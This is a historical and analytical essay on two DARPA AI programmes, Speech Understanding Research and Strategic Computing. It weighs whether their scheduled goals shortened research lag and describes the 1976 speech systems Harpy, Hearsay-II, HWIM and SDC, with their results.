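# Speech Understanding Research and Strategic Computing: two DARPA AI programmes measured against their schedules

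## The two programmes and the claim they are used to test

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded and directed two research programmes in artificial intelligence, Speech Understanding Research from 1971 to 1976 and Strategic Computing from 1983 to 1993. For each, it set dates for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. The speech programme was to produce a computer that could follow spoken sentences, and Strategic Computing was to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason well enough to do military work.

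DARPA has a reputation for getting technology out of laboratories faster than other public funders do. Its admirers often credit the way it manages research, with a practical goal, a timetable, and an official who can move the money. If this method reliably brings technology into use sooner, other agencies have good reason to copy it. In arguments about research policy, people cite the two AI programmes as counter-examples. The programmes do seem to weaken the case for the method, but how much depends on exactly what is claimed for it and on what "delivering on schedule" means, since people use the phrase for at least four different things.

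### DARPA, IPTO and the programme manager

President Eisenhower set up DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It was called ARPA until 1972, when Congress added "Defense" to the name as a reminder that it worked for the Defense Department. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the later programme that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes the early agency as restraining the armed services, which were proposing projects such as an army base on the moon. During the 1960s it began promoting new technology instead. It funded ideas that nobody else would develop, and once someone had shown that an idea could work, it tried to hand it to a military service or a company. DARPA calls this handover "transition".

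The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which operated from 1962 until a reorganisation in 1986, funded most of DARPA's computing research. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA supplied most US support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, so a few officials could steer much of an academic field.

Those officials were the office director and his programme managers. In 1981 DARPA had 147 staff, about half of them programme managers, and a budget of $576.2 million, or roughly $7.7 million per manager. A programme manager picks a problem, finds people who might solve it, argues for the money, and then follows the work closely enough to redirect or end it. Some IPTO managers came from the research community they funded and returned to it after a few years. The managers competed with one another for shares of the budget and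 prided themselves on taking money away from stalled projects.

DARPA does this mostly through contracts, which differ from ordinary research grants. For a grant, the researcher draws up a plan, and the funder judges it, pays, and largely leaves the researcher free to change course if the results suggest it. Under a contract, the agency buys something and can specify what, by when and in what stages. At DARPA the basic document is the "ARPA order", and private firms or agents elsewhere in the Defense Department handle the contracting. The consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), one of the speech contractors, reported to the agency every quarter. Its fifth quarterly progress report, *Speech Understanding Systems*, covers the three months to 31 January 1976 and has the ARPA order number on its cover.

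A contract did not always give ARPA control over the research. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled of ARPA funding in the 1960s that "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". By his account, the contracts worked much like generous grants. This began to change with the Mansfield amendment, which Congress attached to a defence spending act for 1970 and which barred the Defense Department from research without a direct military purpose. Congress repealed it within a year, but the department kept the habits it had formed. Then George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, asked six questions about every proposal: what the limits of current practice were, what state the technology was in, what was new in the idea, how to measure success, what the milestones and "mid-term exams" would be, and how he could tell that the work was progressing. He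 also went through the ARPA orders to make sure they named concrete deliverables. Basic research fell from about 60 per cent of IPTO's funding at the start of the 1970s to 42 per cent in fiscal 1980.

The way managers found contractors also changed. In the 1960s and 1970s a manager could telephone a researcher, and if the two agreed, Roland and Shiman write, the proposal was as good as approved before it arrived. By 1984 new laws required public notices and open competition. Strategic Computing's call for new computer designs drew 92 proposals, 58 from industry and 34 from universities. The manager's own judgement still decided a good deal, and five of the six contracts he let that year went to projects that DARPA already knew well.

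### The two programmes in outline

Lawrence Roberts, then director of IPTO, started Speech Understanding Research in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended a second five years to follow. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, BBN, the System Development Corporation, the Stanford Research Institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A few smaller groups did supporting work in phonetics and linguistics. The main goal was a computer that could understand connected speech (speech without pauses between words) to a written specification agreed in 1971. On 8 September 1976 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system named Harpy. Accounts differ on whether it met the specification or only came close. DARPA then ended the programme and did not fund the follow-on.

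Strategic Computing was much larger. Robert Kahn, who directed IPTO from 1979, conceived it as a way to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, used a 1983 plan promising three military applications to persuade Congress to support it. The contractors included universities such as Carnegie Mellon and MIT, large firms such as Martin Marietta and General Electric, and start-ups such as Thinking Machines, which built computers with very many processors. The main goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. The programme never produced such computers, and by the late 1980s DARPA's managers could see that it would not. They moved the effort towards fast numerical computing under a new name, though the old budget line continued to receive money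 until 1993.

The cost figures for the two programmes are not equally reliable. For the speech programme, the usual figure is $15 million. The National Research Council gives a commitment of $3 million a year for five years, which makes the same total, and in 1977 Wayne Lea, in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*, also called it a five-year, $15-million project. Lea was well placed to know, since he was then co-directing a review of the programme funded by DARPA and the armed services. He had also held a DARPA research contract for work on speech, and his laboratory had been a supporting contractor. But the figure can only be given as "about $15 million", because it is a round commitment rather than an account of what DARPA actually spent.

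Strategic Computing's total was about a billion dollars. The recorded figure, $1,000,417,775.68, is not accurate to the cent. It is the sum of two undated DARPA printouts, for $41,817,979.00 and $958,599,796.68, which Roland obtained in 1998 through a freedom of information request. The printouts do not show whether the agency had promised these sums or paid them. They also contain only one item from before fiscal 1984, a payment of $601,984, although Roland and Shiman report elsewhere that Cooper diverted $6.13 million of fiscal 1983 money to the programme. Secret funds also passed in and out, in roughly equal amounts by one former official's estimate. Before adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars is between sixty and seventy times the cost of the speech programme. Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap but leaves it large.

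### The claim in three strengths

Research lag is the time from a research result, or from the start of a research effort, to routine practical use, so its length depends heavily on the starting point chosen. The National Research Council traces the leading speech recognition program of the late 1990s to work at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975. Its maker, Dragon Systems, launched a general-purpose version for connected speech in July 1997. The lag was 26 years from the start of the Carnegie Mellon work, 22 years from its end, and about four decades from the first machines that recognised spoken digits, which Bell Laboratories built in the 1950s. Comparisons across programmes have to measure from the same kind of event each time, and to routine use rather than to a demonstration.

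Research management is mission-oriented only if it has a stated practical goal, dates, milestones and a manager who can redirect funding. IPTO's managers could redirect funding in the 1960s, but much of the office's AI work had neither dates nor a definite product, so the successes and failures of that period are weak evidence about mission-oriented management. The speech programme and Strategic Computing both had goals and dates from the beginning, so they are better tests.

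Such management could shorten a lag because some of the delay between an idea and its use is just waiting. In January 1977 Cooper, then running a NASA research centre, took a week to approve a new kind of parallel computer for processing images from spacecraft. The request for proposals then took a year to get through the bureaucracy, another ten months passed before the study phase of the contract began, and the machine arrived in May 1983. Procurement took up nearly two of those six years. IPTO often turned proposals round in weeks, and a manager with that freedom can save considerable time. Most of the disagreement over the two AI programmes is about whether he can also speed up discovery, which is much less clear.

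The claim that mission-oriented management shortens the research lag comes in three strengths, and people slide between them.

The claim "It always shortens the lag" covers every programme run in this way, so one clear failure refutes it. Hardly anyone who knows DARPA would defend it, because the agency seeks out projects that will probably fail. Roland and Shiman put the failure rate at perhaps 85 per cent.

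"It reliably shortens the lag" is the version of the claim that matters for policy, because a government can plan around it. A single failure cannot refute it. If "reliably" means four programmes in five, then one in five will fail even when the claim is true, and a critic who looks for a failure will find one. A proper test would measure the success rate across many programmes, chosen without knowing how they ended, and compare it with the rate for similar research under looser management. A single failure still makes the claim somewhat less likely, and a large or typical failure does so more than a freakish one. The 85 per cent figure, if it is anywhere near right, is also hard to reconcile with "reliably" if the word describes individual programmes. A defender would probably have to apply it to the whole portfolio and argue that the few successes arrive so much earlier that they outweigh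 the rest.

"It sometimes shortens the lag" needs only one success. No single failure touches it, and neither do two.

### Four meanings of delivery

The claim that a programme did or did not deliver on schedule may mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

One way a programme can deliver is by building a system that meets a set specification by a deadline. This is the easiest kind of delivery to check, provided that the parties have agreed beforehand how to run the test. According to the National Research Council, the parties in the speech programme had not settled the details at the outset, which led to the quarrel over the result. When DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance.

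The evidence that a programme has fielded a usable system is that people outside the laboratory rely on it for their ordinary work. A demonstration does not count, because a system can pass its test and still be too slow, too costly or too narrow for anyone to want.

*Reaching the broad stated aim.* Sponsors usually pay for what a specification is supposed to lead to, such as computers that people can talk to, or machine intelligence. Judging whether a programme reached such an aim takes more interpretation than checking whether it met its specification, because broad aims are loosely worded and the people in the programme may disagree about what they were. A programme can also miss its aim while some of its components go into service, as happened in Strategic Computing.

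*Bringing the technology into use sooner than otherwise.* This is the only one of the four that is directly about research lag. Nobody can observe it, because it depends on what would have happened, and when, without the programme. Researchers usually estimate it by looking at what everyone else was doing. IBM, for instance, continued to work on speech recognition after DARPA stopped, so some of the later progress would presumably have come anyway. In the 1980s the personal computer industry grew up outside DARPA's plans, and its spending on research and development eventually far exceeded the billion dollars spent on Strategic Computing.

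A programme's lateness is the time between the promised date and the date the technology came into use. Its effect on research lag is the time between the date the technology came into use and the date it would have come into use without the programme. An imaginary programme might promise a working translation machine for 1980. If the machine enters service in 1984, but would otherwise have done so in 1990, the programme was four years late and still shortened the lag by six. If the machine enters service in 1980, but a company would have sold an equivalent in 1979, the programme met its schedule without shortening the lag.

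So a missed deadline alone does not refute even the "always" version of the claim, nor is passing a test on time enough to support the "sometimes" version. A programme counts against mission-oriented management only if it left the technology no nearer to use than it would otherwise have been, which is much harder to show than a missed deadline.

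## Three views of what the programmes show

Writers who have studied Strategic Computing agree that it never produced the thinking machines it promised, but they draw different lessons from it. Some hold that goals with deadlines and active managers speed up research if an agency uses them in the right place. Others hold that nobody can schedule an invention. A few say that the schedules failed but the funding still achieved a lot. The speech programme comes up less often, but each argument applies to it too.

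### Dated goals and active managers speed research up

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney describe the "ARPA model" in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018). Gwern Branwen's *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's history, quotes the core of their description. The model's two elements, which do not include deadlines, are a flexibly administered organisation and programme directors with real authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively.

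Azoulay and colleagues also say that the model belongs in "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system". As people put effort into a technology, its performance tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. On a nascent curve the rapid improvement has yet to begin, and extra effort might bring it forward by years. An innovation system is inefficient if it leaves promising ideas undeveloped, for instance because no company expects to profit from them.

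These conditions exclude technologies that have little need of DARPA because they are near their plateau or companies are already racing to develop them. They also exclude research without a practical goal, which a manager has no basis for directing. The conditions are much easier to apply in hindsight. The flat start of an S-curve looks like the flat line of an idea that will never work, and in 1971 or 1983 nobody could be sure which of the two a given line of AI research was on.

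One view is that such management saves time because all the contractors share a target. Groups that choose their own problems may produce results that do not fit together. Strategic Computing was an unusually ambitious attempt to prevent this. Roland and Shiman call its aim "connection" and describe three levels of it: the people had to work together, the components had to work together, and the finished technology had to reach users. If everyone is working towards the same self-driving vehicle, the vision researchers know roughly how fast a computer to expect, and the computer designers know what kind of calculation to make fast.

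Since nobody knows in advance which approach will work, the manager pays several teams to try different ones at once. Trying five three-year approaches in parallel takes three years instead of fifteen. Funding several teams also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of n teams has an independent chance p of success, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 56 per cent for five teams with a 15 per cent chance each.

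That figure depends heavily on the teams being independent. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, point out that spreading money across several lines of research works only if the lines are sufficiently uncorrelated, which is hard to judge. They think the approach may suit mission-oriented research better than most, and they name DARPA as a long-standing user of it. But adding a sixth team will not help if all of them need a computer that does not exist yet, because they will fail together.

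Common tests show a programme manager which teams are ahead. Stephen Squires, who rose from programme manager to head of Strategic Computing's parent office, tied funding to such results. Under his "maturity model", a good idea could easily get a small budget, but it got larger ones only as it showed results, until a company or a military service took it over. Squires also liked to change one component of a system at a time so he could tell which one had made the difference.

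Franzoni and Veugelers describe the same staged funding among venture capitalists and say it works best for projects that can start small, run quick tests or reach clear interim milestones. They call those conditions "more the exception than the norm" in the natural sciences, since so much of the work needs expensive equipment and long effort. Computing probably meets them more often, because a programmer can change a program and run it again the same day. Even in computing, the requirement is hard to reconcile with the preference for young technologies. The younger a technology is, the harder it is to write a good test for it, because nobody yet knows which partial successes will lead to further progress.

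The next step is to bring in a user early. Researchers who devise their own tests may leave out whatever makes a system useless in practice, and a user will notice it. Eric Gilliam's case study of Strategic Computing's military applications, written for the Good Science Project, gives the example of the Navy, which let contractors run prototypes at Pearl Harbor on the same data that its Pacific headquarters was receiving. The officers there could say at once what was wrong. When the Navy decided to keep the prototype, it was already in the building and did not need a new installation.

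Admirers of the model value the power to stop weak work because all this information is of little use unless somebody can act on it. Yerger (2024), in *A Case Study on DARPA*, lays out their case before criticising it. The argument is that managers can back risky projects because they can stop them early if the results disappoint. Managers also stay for only three to five years and have no career to make inside the agency, so a failure does them little harm. About a quarter of the staff leave each year. The newcomers sometimes revive an idea their predecessors abandoned, and a small change in the idea or the circumstances may make it work.

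This chain shortens the search among possible routes to a goal, but it doesn't make any single discovery easier. Anyone who relies on it therefore has to assume that at least one route was open at the time.

### Invention cannot be scheduled

Roland and Shiman doubt that assumption in the case of machine intelligence. They accept that an agency can plan and manage a very complex system such as the Apollo spacecraft, which had more than seven million parts that all had to be compatible. Apollo was manageable, they argue, because its engineers either had the components or could see how to get them. If one part of such a project falls behind, managers can put more people and money on it until it catches up. In research, somebody still has to invent the components, and Roland and Shiman write that "no rational plan can hope to connect them in advance."

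A planner who wants to fit two components together must know what each will do, how fast, and in what form it will pass on its results. He can look these up for an existing chip, but he has to guess them for a vision program that nobody has invented, and the people designing a computer to run it have to build on his guess. If researchers then fail to produce the program, extra money may not help much, because nobody knows what to spend it on.

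Each part added to a system also lowers its chance of success, because all the parts must succeed, whereas adding competing teams raises the chance that at least one will. If a system needs four inventions, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With eight inventions it falls to 17 per cent. A manager can raise the odds for each part by funding rival teams, but the system still fails if no team can supply one of the parts.

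For research at this stage, Roland and Shiman therefore recommend developing a broad range of capabilities and leaving it to others to combine them. An agency could follow this advice while keeping DARPA's managers, contracts and freedom to move money, but it would have to stop promising a particular machine by a particular year.

Branwen goes further, arguing that the time was not ripe for many of Strategic Computing's goals and that no agency could have made it so. DARPA's spending is small compared with the world's total spending on research, and the obstacles were too big for it to remove. He argues that such an agency can instead "surf" by watching for technologies that are maturing anyway, exploiting them quickly, and filling gaps that others have overlooked. It can do this well because it has a view of the whole field and the freedom to act on what it sees, but it usually cannot create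 a new field from nothing.

This leaves little reason to blame the managers. Roland and Shiman begin their book with an old dispute among historians over whether the state of technology determines what people build or whether people and politics do, and set out to weigh both. Branwen thinks their own evidence led them, rather reluctantly, to conclude that technology does. He allows that staff turnover and political interference may have disrupted the programme, but compares this to "shooting a dead horse". Roland and Shiman are less definite. They conclude that the programme went where the technology allowed, but also write that the turnover alone was enough to upset so ambitious a plan.

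The claim that the time was not ripe can be made after any failure, so it needs evidence beyond the failure itself, and Branwen has some. The fast computers that the programme depended on did arrive, but expert systems, which reason with if-then rules taken from human specialists, could not make use of them. DARPA also backed gallium arsenide as a faster material for chips than silicon. Companies with every reason to succeed and none of DARPA's management problems pursued it for another two decades after the programme ended, and it still found only a small niche.

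His point about DARPA's size is weaker. It may hold for chips, where the industry itself spends far more than the agency. But DARPA was for decades the main US funder of AI, so it helped decide which ideas matured at all by paying for the years of work they needed first.

### The schedules failed but the investment paid

John Alic's *Computer technology*, a review published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2003, a year after Roland and Shiman's book, said of Strategic Computing that "it would be misleading to label the undertaking a failure", mainly because nobody has a good way to score a programme of this kind. Scientists judge research by citing it and building on it, customers judge a commercial product by buying it, and armed forces judge a weapon by using it. Strategic Computing combined research, product development and military procurement, but in Alic's view it was not enough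 of any one of them to be evaluated straightforwardly. Its technical goals also had to change as researchers settled old uncertainties and ran into new problems, so judging the programme against its original plan may fault managers for responding to what researchers learned.

Alic also thought it was too soon to tell, because new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field and the programme had ended only ten years before. He conceded that there were few civilian spin-offs so far, but pointed out that the ARPANET, the DARPA computer network from which the internet grew, had expanded slowly for three decades before the public noticed. This was a fair point in 2003, but the 20 years ended in 2013, and any argument today that the investment in Strategic Computing was worthwhile has to be based on its results.

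Even a good return on the money would not show that the management worked. Alic sees Strategic Computing as a small version of US computing policy, which was uncoordinated and sometimes contradictory but still drove the technology forward for half a century. Roland and Shiman similarly describe the programme as a pot of money that supported the technology base (the component research on chips, computers and software), rather than a coordinated effort to achieve machine intelligence. They judge that it probably spent its funds as effectively as any government research programme. If they are right, the results may be due to the funding rather than the management, and a funder that exercised less control might have done as well with the same billion dollars. Testing this would require comparing the programme with what DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after it, which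 Alic complains that Roland and Shiman's book does not cover.

Gilliam does give the targets some credit. The three military applications Cooper promised were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots (the Pilot's Associate), and planning software for commanders. Gilliam treats them as both products and a means of directing research. Researchers can improve a component for years without learning that it fails outside the laboratory. Once a contractor has to install it in a vehicle or a cockpit alongside everyone else's, its weaknesses show and the agency can direct money to them. Gilliam suggests that the vehicle, the most disappointing of the three as a product, may have done more for the underlying research than the other two combined.

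Some of the people involved saw it this way at the time. Ronald Ohlander, the DARPA manager for AI, considered the vehicle far more of a stretch than the other applications, but he thought that trying out ideas on a real machine would expose their shortcomings and speed up progress in the field. Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, the Air Force's chief engineer and manager for the Pilot's Associate, wrote in 1991 that "the program often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". The gaps they listed included methods for reasoning under uncertainty, modelling the pilot, and checking that a program built on expert knowledge works correctly. They presented this need as consistent with the project's goal of creating demand for better components. Roland and Shiman could also cite the sentence, since they argue that nobody can schedule a design that calls for nonexistent technology.

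This defence could excuse almost any failure, because every failed system exposes some gap. A gap counts as a return on the investment only if researchers would not have found it more cheaply and if finding it changed what they did next. Cooper did want the applications to steer the research, so Gilliam is not inventing that purpose after the event. But DARPA also presented the applications to Congress as equipment that the armed services would get.

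Gilliam acknowledges that the pull can go wrong. The vehicle contractor faced a series of public demonstrations and came to concentrate on passing the next one, often with existing techniques, which was nearly the opposite of the application's purpose. He credits DARPA with shifting the effort to Carnegie Mellon within a few years, and adds that it is hard to say what the machine vision work would have left behind without that university's unusual ability to run engineering projects.

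### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about what counts as delivery. Cooper offered Congress working systems by stated dates, and a reader who holds DARPA to that offer will judge it strictly. Roland and Shiman ask whether the components formed a system that reached its users. Alic and Gilliam give credit for components that were used on their own, and Gilliam also gives credit for learning what was missing. People can disagree about the speech programme in the same way.

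The cause of the delays matters more for policy. If the science was immature, better managers would have made little difference, and the lesson is that an agency should not promise whole systems whose parts nobody has invented. If the managers were at fault, Strategic Computing was a poor test of the ARPA model and is weaker evidence against it, though a model that agencies often carry out badly is still unreliable in practice. Yerger argues that the risk of bad execution is constant. DARPA's independence depends on politicians who can withdraw it, and he finds that over time congressional oversight has grown and the agency has shifted towards the short-term priorities of the armed services. A single manager in charge of a field can also be wrong, with nobody in a position to correct him.

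Another question is whether the later successes came sooner because of the programmes, and self-driving cars show how hard it is to answer. Branwen calls DARPA's vehicles of the 1980s useless, but he also traces a direct line from them to the agency's later races for driverless vehicles and from those to today's robotaxis. One can take this as proof that the attempt came decades too early, or as proof that starting early helped in the end. Deciding between the two would require knowing roughly when robotaxis would have arrived if DARPA had spent nothing on vehicles in the 1980s.

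It is also unclear how far the two cases generalise. Both programmes came from one agency and one field, and neither was chosen at random. Strategic Computing gets much of its attention because it is unusually well documented. Azoulay and colleagues knew of no academic researchers other than Roland and Shiman who had received internal access to DARPA's archives. Most later writers on the programme, including Branwen, Alic and Gilliam, rely heavily on Roland and Shiman's book, so their agreement about the facts is weaker evidence than it seems. Yerger doubts that even a good record at DARPA would carry over to other agencies, because DARPA has its freedom partly because it is small and inconspicuous. A government that copied the model on a large scale would attract the political attention that DARPA has partly escaped.

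## Did the speech programme meet its 1976 goal?

The speech programme is easier to judge than most research, because its planners wrote down in 1971 what a successful system would have to do. The contractors had four systems ready for testing in September 1976, and one of them, Harpy, met almost every requirement that was measured. It is harder to settle whether the requirements were demanding enough.

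### The 1971 specification

Lawrence Roberts initially wanted much more than the 1976 goal. He asked a study group under Allen Newell whether anyone could build, in three years, a system that understood a 10,000-word vocabulary from any number of speakers, in real time and with noisy input. After a couple of days of discussion, the group told him no, but it thought the attempt was well worth the risk if he allowed five years and accepted more modest requirements. William Woods, who led the speech project at BBN, gave this account at a DARPA meeting four years later, recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975).

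Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the list that the group settled on. The system had to:

- accept connected speech
- from many cooperative speakers of General American English
- in a quiet room, through a good microphone
- with slight tuning for each speaker, who would have to adapt only in ways that came naturally
- using a "slightly selected" vocabulary of 1,000 words
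- with a highly artificial syntax and a highly constrained task
- while interacting gracefully with the user
- making less than 10 per cent semantic error
- running in a few times real time on a computer that executes 100 million instructions a second
- and be ready to demonstrate in 1976, "with a moderate chance of success".

A semantic error is a mistake about what the speaker wants. If someone asks a computer to list some articles and it mishears a small word but still retrieves the right ones, it has made a word error but not a semantic error. The group set its limit on semantic errors because it wanted a machine that would do what people asked, which did not require a perfect transcript.

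The contractors' working figure for the computing limit was 300 million instructions per second of speech. This is the number of instructions that a computer executing 100 million a second would carry out if it ran at three times real time, taking three seconds to process each second of speech. Expressing the limit in instructions let the contractors develop their programs on the much slower computers they had. Woods, Bates and colleagues (1974), in *Natural Communication with Computers*, say that Roberts played down immediate real-time operation when he first briefed the study group. BBN accordingly designed for computers that it expected to exist in the near future. The 1974 account does not quite fit Woods's later recollection that Roberts had asked for real-time operation.

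Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon, stresses in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977) that the study group deliberately chose specific performance goals. Researchers had almost no experience with connected speech in 1971, so a vague aim would have left DARPA with little basis for comparing projects. DARPA used the goals at the halfway point, in November 1973, when a steering committee evaluated preliminary systems from all five main contractors. The committee recommended that BBN and Carnegie Mellon continue, and that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and the System Development Corporation (SDC) combine their efforts. Lincoln Laboratory stopped building complete systems.

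Systems were allowed to use an artificial syntax because of a theory about how people understand speech. Sounds run together in connected speech, and a listener often cannot identify them without knowing what the speaker might plausibly be saying. Early in the programme, Dennis Klatt and Kenneth Stevens at MIT tested this on themselves with spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's energy at each frequency over time. Looking through a narrow slot that showed about three speech sounds at once, they got 25 to 30 per cent of the sounds wrong, even though they could give partial descriptions such as "a back vowel". When they then used a computer program to look up words that fitted these descriptions, and drew on everything they knew about English, they identified 96 per cent of the words. Woods told the 1975 meeting that most of the remaining mistakes were confusions between "a" and "the".

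The experiment suggested that knowledge of language could make up for poor recognition of speech sounds. Klatt and Stevens, however, had a lifetime's knowledge of English, and nobody knew how to program that into a computer. A small artificial grammar was an easy substitute because it only had to specify which words could come next, not why.

### How Harpy worked

Reddy counted 10 to 15 major decisions in the design of a speech system, with three to ten reasonable options for each, or between a million and a hundred million possible designs. His group therefore built a series of systems that it expected to throw away. Hearsay-I, which it demonstrated in 1972, got 69 per cent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, which followed in 1974, stored its knowledge in a single network and examined every path through it. It got 51 per cent wrong but ran five to ten times more slowly than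 Hearsay-I. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), grew out of an effort to find out which design choices in these two programs had mattered. Harpy kept Dragon's idea of a single network but gave up the exhaustive search.

Most of the work took place before anyone spoke. The designers wrote a grammar listing the permitted sentences, and a compiler turned it into a network of words. Erman and colleagues give the example of a small grammar that allows "please help" followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". All six sentences start with "please", and the network then branches to "help" and "show".

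The compiler then replaced every word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations. It also applied rules for the places where words meet, because a word's pronunciation can depend on its neighbours. In "please show", for instance, the end of the first word tends to blend into the start of the next. Each point in the resulting network, or state, stood for a single speech sound, and any route from beginning to end was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. The network for Harpy's 1,011-word test language had 15,000 states and took 13 hours to compile.

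The program cut the recorded speech into short segments and compared each one with stored templates, each representing a speech sound or a variant of one. The version of the segmenter that Erman and colleagues describe had 98 templates. The templates came from the speaker's own training sentences, which was the "slight tuning" that the specification allowed. Each comparison produced a score for how well the segment matched. If we treat the scores as penalties, the program had to find the route through the network with the smallest total.

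Harpy did this by beam search. It processed the segments from left to right, extending every remaining route by one sound at each step. If two routes reached the same state, it kept the better one. It then discarded every route whose total was worse than the best by more than a fixed margin, the width of the beam.

Suppose the user of the tiny grammar says "please help me", the program has just processed "please", and the margin is 4. The opening sound of "help" was indistinct and matches the start of "show" slightly better than the start of "help". The penalties below are invented.

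| Segment after "please" | Total for "help" | Total for "show" | Cut-off (best total + 4) | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Keeps both |
| 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 8 | Keeps both |
| 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 + 4 = 10 (then "me") or 6 + 5 = 11 (then "us") | 9 | Drops both "show" routes |

If Harpy had kept only the best route, it would have chosen "show" at the first segment and been unable to recover. Keeping every route would also have led to the right answer, but in a network of 15,000 states most of the effort would have gone into hopeless routes. Harpy typically matched only about 3 per cent of the states, or roughly 450. It matched more when the sounds were ambiguous and many routes had similar totals, and fewer when one route was clearly ahead.

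The drawback was that if the speaker mumbled badly enough, the correct route could fall outside the beam, and the program would discard it for good. Harpy's designers set the margin by trial and error, making it wide enough for a route to survive several poor matches. The method long outlasted Harpy, and *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) describes it as the most widely used search technique in the field for decades.

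### Hearsay-II, HWIM and the SDC system

For three years the Carnegie Mellon group had put most of its effort into Hearsay-II, which had a more ambitious design than Harpy. Harpy's compiler needed all its knowledge in one rigid form, whereas Hearsay-II used separate programs called knowledge sources, each dealing with one aspect of speech, such as syllables, words or grammar. These programs communicated only by posting guesses, each with a credibility rating, to a shared store called the blackboard. A new guess could trigger any program that could use it, and a scheduler chose which waiting program to run next according to how much each was likely to help. This design let researchers add or replace a knowledge source without rewriting the rest.

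Erman and colleagues follow the system through one question to a database of research abstracts, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. One program divided the sound into labelled segments. Another grouped the segments into likely syllables, and a third looked up words containing those syllables, usually finding about 50 candidates for each syllable position. These early guesses were poor. The candidates included only about three-quarters of the words speakers had said, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among 20 or so rivals.

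The system therefore looked anywhere in the sentence for short runs of words that could stand next to each other and matched the sound well. Other programs then extended a run in both directions, predicting which words the grammar allowed next and checking each against the sound. When no competing guess was worth pursuing, the system accepted the sentence and turned it into a database query. In one experiment, this method got 33 per cent of sentences wrong, against 53 per cent for a version that started from single words at the beginning of the sentence and worked to the right.

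BBN's system, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), answered questions about a travel budget. Like Hearsay-II, it started from promising words and built outwards. It differed mainly in having a central control program that called the other parts directly. With one of its search strategies, HWIM could guarantee that the first complete sentence it found had the best score of any it could find, which neither Carnegie Mellon system could do.

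BBN also developed HWIM in an unusual way, with researchers at first acting the parts of components that did not yet exist. One read spectrograms and sent the results to the computer by teletype, while another did the work of the components that would handle grammar, meaning and overall strategy. Once they understood a job well enough to write rules for it, they replaced themselves with a program. This taught them a great deal about the problem but left little time to refine the system. The quarterly report *Speech Understanding Systems* shows that in January 1976, eight months before the deadline, HWIM still used a 702-word dictionary. BBN was preparing a larger one and had just replaced the program that analysed grammar.

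SRI and SDC never completed their joint system. SRI ran its part, which handled grammar, meaning and conversation, only with a simulated word recogniser, so SRI has no results on real speech. SDC tested its own system on a data-retrieval task with a 1,000-word vocabulary.

### The results of September 1976

Erman and colleagues reproduce the best available comparison, which comes from Wayne Lea's review of the programme. "Computing" here means the number of instructions, in millions, needed to process each second of speech. The working limit was about 300.

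| System | Test | Training sentences per speaker | Branching factor | Semantic error | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 sentences, 3 men and 2 women | 20 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 sentences, 1 man | 20 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 sentences, 3 men | None | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 sentences, 1 man | None | 105 | 76% | 92 |

The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence. Hearsay-II has two values because Carnegie Mellon tested it with two grammars, and it made far more mistakes with the looser one.

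Harpy transcribed 91 per cent of its sentences without a mistake and understood 95 per cent. The specification set its limit on semantic error, so 95 per cent is the figure to compare with the target of more than 90 per cent. The gap between the two kinds of accuracy was wider for a slightly improved Hearsay-II, which at the end of 1976 understood 91 per cent of sentences but transcribed only 81 per cent without a mistake.

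Harpy did better than required on the measured items. Its error rate was half the permitted maximum, and it used less than a tenth of the permitted computing. On the 100-million-instruction computer the study group had in mind, it would have needed about 0.28 seconds to process each second of speech. Carnegie Mellon recorded its test sentences in a computer terminal room, which was noisier than the quiet room specified, and made no attempt to exclude similar-sounding words from the 1,011-word vocabulary. Erman and colleagues judge Harpy the only system that clearly met and exceeded the specification. Reddy calls the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

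Reddy was hardly neutral, since he had built Harpy with Lowerre and written the Hearsay-II paper with three others. But the figures support the claim for Harpy fairly well. An error rate of 5 per cent on 184 sentences is about nine mistakes. If the sentences are treated as independent trials, a system with a true error rate between roughly 2 and 9 per cent could easily produce that result, so Harpy is unlikely to have passed by luck.

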